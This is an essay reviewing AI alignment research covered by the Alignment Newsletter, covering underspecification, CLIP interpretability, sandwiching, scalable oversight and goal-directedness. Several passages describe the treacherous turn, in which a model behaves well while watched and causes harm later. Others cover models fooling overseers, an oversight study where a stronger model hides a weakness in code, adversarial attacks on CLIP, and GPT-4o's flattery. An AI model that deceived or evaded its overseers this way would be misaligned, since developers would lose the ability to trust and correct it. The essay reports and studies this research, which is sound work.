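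Liu still assumes that the next token is usually fairly predictable, but this is a much weaker assumption about reality than a low-dimensional surface or a Zipf distribution. The disagreement matters for forecasting because better network designs can do much to improve the exponent if the architecture determines it, but not if the data do. In Liu's theory, with the best balance of model size and data, the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of training compute. Liu's most optimistic estimate for future designs is the square root.

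### Models with the same score that behave differently

A scaling law predicts how well a model will do on data like its training data, but that score doesn't determine how the model will behave on other data. The first entry in Alignment Newsletter #134 covered work by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller, Dan Moldovan and colleagues on underspecification, where many different models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Training produces one of these models, and which one is effectively arbitrary.

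One example was an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. If this is 0.2 a day, the disease might have a transmission rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1, so that people stay infectious for ten days on average, or rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so that they stay infectious for two and a half days. The early case counts would look the same. In the standard model, though, the first disease eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 58%.

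D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by changing only the random seed, which determines details such as a network's starting weights. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) on ordinary test images. On ImageNet-C, a set of images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the standard deviation ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, depending on the corruption. They ran similar experiments on medical images and language.

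Shah didn't think the problem was especially new, but he liked the explanation. He connected it with inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model pursues the goal its developers intended. He thought worries about inner alignment were mainly about underspecification, since a model with the right goal and a model with a wrong one could behave identically throughout training. Issue #141 included a small example from Grégoire Déletang and colleagues, in which a program had learned to walk to an apple in a world where the apple's position was correlated with the type of floor, grass or sand. Watching the program in training couldn't show whether it was following the apple or the floor, so the researchers simulated worlds in which the two were no longer correlated.

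Shah thought the effect in D'Amour's experiments was small. Even the outlier of 0.024 seemed modest to him for a test on altered images. This is a fair criticism of the experiments as evidence that accuracy is unpredictable, but models with similar accuracy may still work differently. Two models can both score 70% and fail on different images. Changing the seed also wouldn't reveal a flaw that every model shared. If floor type were easier to learn than apples, every seed might produce a program that follows the floor, and the variation between them would be close to zero.

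In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argued more generally that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways. They concluded that standard testing can't provide assurance that a widely deployed general system is safe. They wanted researchers to study how structure in the data produces structure in the trained model.

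### Neurons in CLIP and a curve detector built by hand

In issue #142, Shah summarised two studies that looked inside networks to examine what they had learned. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Gabriel Goh and colleagues, appeared in the online journal Distill in March 2021 and concerned CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and their captions. The researchers tested individual neurons by generating images that made a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and by searching a collection of existing images for those that produced the strongest response.

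Some neurons responded to a subject in whatever form it appeared. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the word "spider", as well as to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. A neuron for positive feeling responded to images of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". Others corresponded to famous people, religions, regions or facial emotions. Some reflected stereotypes. A neuron for immigration responded to Latin America, and one for terrorism responded to the Middle East.

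The method didn't explain everything CLIP could do. CLIP could often recognise a picture of San Francisco, and sometimes which part of the city it showed. But Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco neuron, and no sign that CLIP was combining "California" with "city".

CLIP's sensitivity to writing also made it easy to mislead. When the researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. Shah disliked the suggestion that this was an elementary mistake. He argued that CLIP had to complete a caption with a single class name, and the picture contained both an apple and the word, so CLIP might represent both and still choose "iPod". Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI research, replied with evidence that better-worded prompts made such errors much less common, and Shah drafted a note about it for the next newsletter.

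A second entry on CLIP complicated this explanation. Stanislav Fort tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Adding a label to each image naming the correct class raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. But changes to the pixels too slight for a person to notice could make CLIP wrong even with the correct label in place. Adding a fresh label then made it right again, and Fort could keep alternating, with the latest change determining CLIP's answer each time. An ambiguous caption might explain the apple, but not why invisible changes override a correct label. Fort's further experiments, some of which changed only the label or only the rest of the image, produced no clear answer.

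The title of #142, "The quest to understand a network well enough to reimplement it by hand", referred to a stricter test of whether researchers understand a network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied ten neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and traced how the network builds them from simpler parts. Early neurons respond to edges at particular angles, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the ten neurons combine those into curves. One of the researchers then set the weights for a curve detector by hand, without looking at the originals, and the detector worked.

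The hand-built version had about 50,000 parameters. Nobody had to work out each one separately, because the detectors are nearly copies of one another at different angles, and many of the neurons feeding them follow the same pattern. Shah estimated that this reduced the work about fiftyfold. A working hand-built detector is better evidence of understanding than a set of images that activate a neuron, because a wrong account of the mechanism would probably produce a detector that failed. The explanation was still incomplete, since the hand-built detector handled colours and textures less well than the original.

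Shah was enthusiastic about the progress but noted that 50,000 parameters was far fewer than the billions in a large language model. GPT-3 had 3.5 million times as many. He also wondered whether language models would contain anything like the rotated copies that had saved so much work, or whether only vision models did.

In October 2021, Shah returned to the subject in Alignment Newsletter Podcast #168, which covered a call for research proposals by Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Curve Circuits*. Olah wanted researchers to aim at fully reverse engineering a modern network, such as an image classifier, as a step towards a method that could be applied to any network with little effort. Auditors could then catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. The curve detectors were still the largest example of such reverse engineering. One obstacle was that some neurons respond to several unrelated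 concepts, so researchers can't label each neuron with a single concept and then interpret the connections between neurons. Shah considered interpretability one of the few areas where nearly everyone agreed that further progress was especially valuable, because it might expose a network that was deliberately working against its developers. Olah later pursued this programme on language models at Anthropic, the AI company he had helped found.

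## Proposals for alignment research and AI governance

Olah wanted to find out what a network has learned by examining its internals. Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors report underlay the quarter's forecasts, suggested an approach that doesn't require looking inside the model. Her post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the highlight of #141, argued that researchers should look for tasks at which the largest existing models could outperform the people training them, and then try to get the models to perform that well.

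### Medical advice from GPT-3

GPT-3's training data contained an enormous amount about illnesses and remedies, and Cotra thought the model could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, so its answer to a question about a symptom would resemble what some internet user might have written, right or wrong. Cotra called a model narrowly superhuman if it could potentially outperform some group of people at a particular task. Aligning the model meant getting it to use its full abilities to help those people.

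Cotra was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, where no program can score the result. She excluded AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which plays better than any human, because the rules of Go settle who has won. She also excluded simply training a larger model, which adds ability instead of drawing out the ability a model already has, and building in expert knowledge for one application, as a company might. She wanted techniques that would carry over to other tasks and to stronger models.

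The closest existing work was a 2020 project by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained models on people's judgments of which summary of a Reddit post was better, until people preferred the models' summaries to those the posters had written. Shah described this as bringing out GPT-3's latent ability, although the models were smaller relatives of GPT-3, with at most 6.7 billion parameters. Cotra pointed out that people could still judge the summaries, even if they couldn't write such good ones. She knew of no published work in which a model had also surpassed its overseers' judgment.

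To get closer to that situation, she proposed "sandwiching". Researchers choose a model that is better at a task than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less capable group then tries to train the model to the experts' standard. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, perhaps by having it explain its decisions or by splitting the work into parts they can check. The experts only judge the result at the end, so researchers can find out whether their method worked. They won't have this check once a model is better than everyone.

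Shah listed four benefits. The most important was that researchers who had already dealt with ordinary alignment problems would have time to think about new ones when they appeared. He was thinking especially of the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well in training because it has worked out that its developers are watching, then causes harm later. The work would also build practical skill and infrastructure, and produce better AI assistants for a world changing ever faster. Finally, it might help researchers discover or verify a lasting solution to alignment, which Cotra guessed accounted for between a third and three quarters of the value.

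She also expected the field to grow easily, because a good software engineer might retrain in six to twelve months and every new model would bring new tasks to work on. Shah especially agreed with this point. He called the research a strong baseline. He thought his own conceptual work was more important for the moment, but said he wouldn't be surprised if he took up such a project within two years.

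He was already preparing a benchmark to encourage such research. This appears to have been BASALT, which he and his colleagues launched in July 2021. It gave programs four tasks in Minecraft, including building a house in the style of a village, and supplied no reward function. People compared recordings of the programs and decided which had done better. BASALT tested learning from human feedback on fuzzy tasks, but not how well people can oversee a model more capable than they are, because the programs were much worse at these tasks than the people judging them.

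Shah summarized the main argument accurately but left out sandwiching. This was a serious omission because sandwiching was Cotra's most concrete proposal and her answer to the strongest objection.

### The objections and Cotra's replies

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made that objection in the comments. People can't reliably evaluate a model that knows more than they do, so training on their feedback produces answers that look good to them but may not be good. He thought any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback was doomed. Worse, such projects would produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their outputs had been optimised to impress.

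Wentworth thought sandwiching did address this, and called it the most promising part of the post. But he gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that worked across domains without major conceptual progress. He compared the problem to writing a contract when only the business owner knows what she wants and only her lawyer knows the law. Owners and lawyers have had centuries to learn to write contracts as good as those of an owner who is also a lawyer, and he thought they still usually fell short.

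Shah replied that the owner might do as well if she could study law for a year. That is too expensive in ordinary business, but he saw some hope in AI methods meant to simulate an enormous team of copies of the owner, since such a team might draft as good a contract as the expert. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem, so nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard. She added that failed attempts could lead to the conceptual progress Wentworth wanted, and she thought a successful sandwiching experiment would impress machine-learning researchers more than ordinary human feedback would. Wentworth answered that if the real problem proved too hard for anyone, the most impressive results would be the ones that avoided it.

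Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft. Shah said their comments were more positive than he had expected. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 contained medical knowledge its users couldn't access, but he was more hopeful about finding that knowledge inside the network than about pushing on a "solid black box" from the outside. He also warned against assuming that a method would keep working because it had worked in a sandwiching experiment, because a later model might understand human psychology well enough to fool its overseers, or change the world so much that its training no longer applied.

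Cotra changed the draft to put less emphasis on human feedback and added a note on looking inside language models. She wasn't convinced that existing tools for this would still work once a model used concepts that people lacked. She conceded that her projects weren't designed to address the treacherous turn. She expected that milder forms of deception would appear first and that researchers could study them, and noted that most other alignment research didn't address the problem directly either.

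Hubinger worried that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would waste a lot of effort on engineering specific to medicine. He would rather have researchers try to make it answer questions honestly. Cotra feared that a call for honesty would lead people to correct mistakes they could easily spot, instead of working on the interesting cases, where the model had information they lacked. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, though he still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

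Another reader asked whether GPT-3 had a good model of medicine that was obscured by its imitation of internet users, or had learned only a jumble of things people say, with nothing to separate the true from the false. In the second case, no training signal could bring out good advice unless someone supplied the medical knowledge. Cotra agreed that her proposal depended on finding tasks where poor performance came mostly from misalignment rather than a lack of ability.

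### Later tests with weaker overseers

A reviewer who revisited Cotra's post 20 months later found little subsequent work on sandwiching, although many people were by then using human feedback to train language models. Two studies from 2025 give better evidence of who was right.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tried to draw out a pretrained model's knowledge without any human labels. The method searched for the labels that fitted a set of examples together best, meaning that the model could predict each label from the others and none contradicted one another. It then trained the model on those labels. In checking mathematical solutions, judging whether statements were true and comparing chatbot replies, this worked about as well as training on correct labels, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. In guessing an author's gender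 from blog posts, which people do poorly, the method reached about 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people.

This supports Cotra's belief that models have abilities their overseers can't teach them. It also partly answers the reader's question, because the method failed when the target was something the model wouldn't pick out on its own, such as an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. But the method doesn't solve sandwiching, because it used no human overseers and nothing in it would stop a model from settling on a consistent set of answers that nobody wanted.

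In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the stronger model works against its overseer. They had language models of different strengths play four games. In one, the overseer had to find a weakness that the other model had hidden in a computer program. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model was 400 Elo points ahead in general ability. (In chess, a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%.) They allowed for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing one somewhat stronger than itself.

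| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden weakness in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fell further as the gap widened. Debate did much better than the other games, so the form of oversight matters a great deal, but oversight through debate still failed almost half the time. A method that depends on the model's cooperation, as Wen's does, may work well and still give no protection against the treacherous turn.

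Wentworth's warning about human feedback has held up too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering, and the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' ratings.

### What makes a system goal-directed

The treacherous turn assumes that a model has a goal it pursues beyond its training. Shah had questioned in earlier posts whether advanced AI must have goals, but he relied on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed". In #135 he summarised a literature review by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman of what others meant by the term. They found five recurring ideas, which a thermostat set to 20°C can illustrate.

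- **A restricted set of goals.** Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely the one that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. If such functions count as goals, everything is goal-directed. "Keep the room at 20°C" is simple enough to pass.
- **Explainability.** Describing a system by its goal should predict its behaviour better than describing its mechanism. The thermostat gains little here, because "it turns the heating on below 20°C" is just as short and at least as accurate.
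- **Generalisation.** The system should adapt when circumstances change. A thermostat copes with an open window, but if someone holds a candle to its sensor, it will let the room freeze.
- **Far-sightedness.** The system should consider the long-term effects of its actions. A basic thermostat responds only to the present temperature. Shimi and colleagues found this requirement almost entirely in writing on AI alignment.
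- **Efficiency.** More goal-directed systems should move towards their goals faster. They needn't always succeed, so a thermostat connected to a feeble boiler is no less goal-directed for that.

The thermostat fits the first idea well, the third and fifth partly, and the others badly. Philosophers following Daniel Dennett, who was willing to attribute beliefs and desires to thermostats, would count it anyway.

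Shah's summary originally introduced these as five properties that "should be true" of a goal-directed system. Shimi objected that he and his co-authors had only extracted them from the literature, so that anyone proposing a definition would have to discuss them. Shah changed the wording. He also deleted a sentence that treated goal-directedness as a matter of behaviour and optimisation as a matter of internal mechanism, because the review covered behavioural and mechanistic views of both. The later post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* reproduces Shah's list but repeats the original mistake, introducing it as five properties that behaviourally goal-directed systems have.

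Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard (2025) doubt that any list could settle the matter. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* examines a measure on which a mouse in a maze is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that its moves can be predicted by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese. But the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same path. If a second mouse enters the maze, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure of the system itself.

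They also tested whether goals can be read from a network's internals by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The work they were criticising used networks' activations, which are often easier to interpret than raw weights, and the failure of two kinds of classifier doesn't show that the information is absent.

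The argument from the mouse is stronger, but experiments can at least narrow the possibilities. If the mouse ignores a nearer piece of bread, hunger alone doesn't explain its path. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests, in which researchers intervene on a system to distinguish an apparent goal from one that a mechanism actually stores and maintains. No finite set of interventions will rule out every rival description of the system, but safety work may only need to rule out the dangerous ones.

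### Machines that cooperate

Issue #133 took its title from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues about systems with several agents. They expected much research on cooperation to focus on agents with identical interests. They also wanted researchers to study agents whose interests partly conflict, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise in those cases.

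Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2025) list four requirements for cooperation in this research programme: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. When two self-driving cars meet at a narrow bridge, for example, each must predict what the other will do, signal its own intentions and be able to make a believable promise to wait. A shared rule about who goes first makes this easier.

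Understanding can fail even with unlimited data. In a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Jesse Clifton gives the example of a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. After many rounds, an observer learns that the second player always rejects offers below $4. This player may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or may have firmly committed to refusing unfair ones. As with neural networks, the problem is underspecification. Both explanations fit every round so far, but they predict different behavior in a final, one-off game. Someone who assumes the player is building a reputation and offers $1 in that game will get nothing if the player is actually committed to refusing unfair offers.

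In the same issue, Shah argued that the greatest potential lay in AI that helps other agents, including people, cooperate, because this could also reduce the risk of war or pandemics. He was less sure about the methods. Dafoe and colleagues favoured training agents together by reinforcement learning, while Shah thought it might be better to start with a large language model and use human judgments to finetune it to be cooperative. Most of today's general-purpose agents are finetuned language models, which supports his guess.

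Within months, the research programme had its own nonprofit, the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation now also teaches the subject. Its *Cooperative Infrastructure* is a four-and-a-half-hour unit on mechanisms such as reputation, norms and punishment.

### Governance

The title of #138 referred to *Solving for X?* (2021), by the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas. They argued that AI governance had mostly dealt with clearly defined problems that were already known, which was necessary but insufficient. They distinguished four levels of work. The first two, business as usual and puzzle-solving, take the problem as given. At the third, researchers look for ways AI might disrupt governance itself, and at the fourth they consider the long-term course of society.

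With autonomous weapons, for instance, a lawyer might apply the existing laws of war or draft a new treaty, while someone looking for problems might ask whether AI will change how countries negotiate and enforce treaties. The argument is sensible, but it gives little guidance on how much effort to move from known problems to unknown ones. Maas continued the theme in his 2023 review of the field, which treats work that clarifies problems as a separate category.

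Shah was more critical of a rule he had faced as an author. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required papers to include a statement of their broader impact. In a paper covered in #140, Carina Prunkl and colleagues argued that the policy could encourage reflection, but warned that it could also trivialise ethics or give a false sense of security. They recommended clearer guidance, prizes for good statements and making the statements count in peer review.

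In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah said his own experience had been mainly frustrating. He could easily write that research on cooperation between programs would lead to helpful personal assistants, which sounded right, but he didn't particularly expect it to be true. A serious forecast would usually need its own paper. He suspected that reviewers wanted the easy version and that nobody would read or care about a good one. He feared that if the statements became popular, a consensus might harden around views people had formed with very little thought.

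His objections count especially against Prunkl's proposal to make statements affect acceptance, which would give authors a reason to try harder, but also a stronger reason to write what reviewers wanted to hear. Shah nevertheless thought many of the proposals would help. NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist that includes a question about negative social impacts.

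The last governance item was the final report of the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. Shah said in #141 that he hadn't read the report, which is over 750 pages long, and he based his entry on other people's commentary. The commission recommended having the armed forces ready by 2025 for widespread use of AI, spending $35 billion on the American semiconductor industry, and doubling non-military research funding each year until it reached $32 billion.

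Jon Rodriguez, a correspondent of Shah's, picked out the commission's passages on safety. The commission acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment. Rodriguez believed this was one of the first such calls by a leading world government, a slight overstatement because the commission could only advise. The commission also stated that the United States prohibits AI from authorising a nuclear launch, and recommended talks with China and Russia to prevent military AI from escalating a conflict faster than people could intervene.

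Congress went beyond the semiconductor proposal in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
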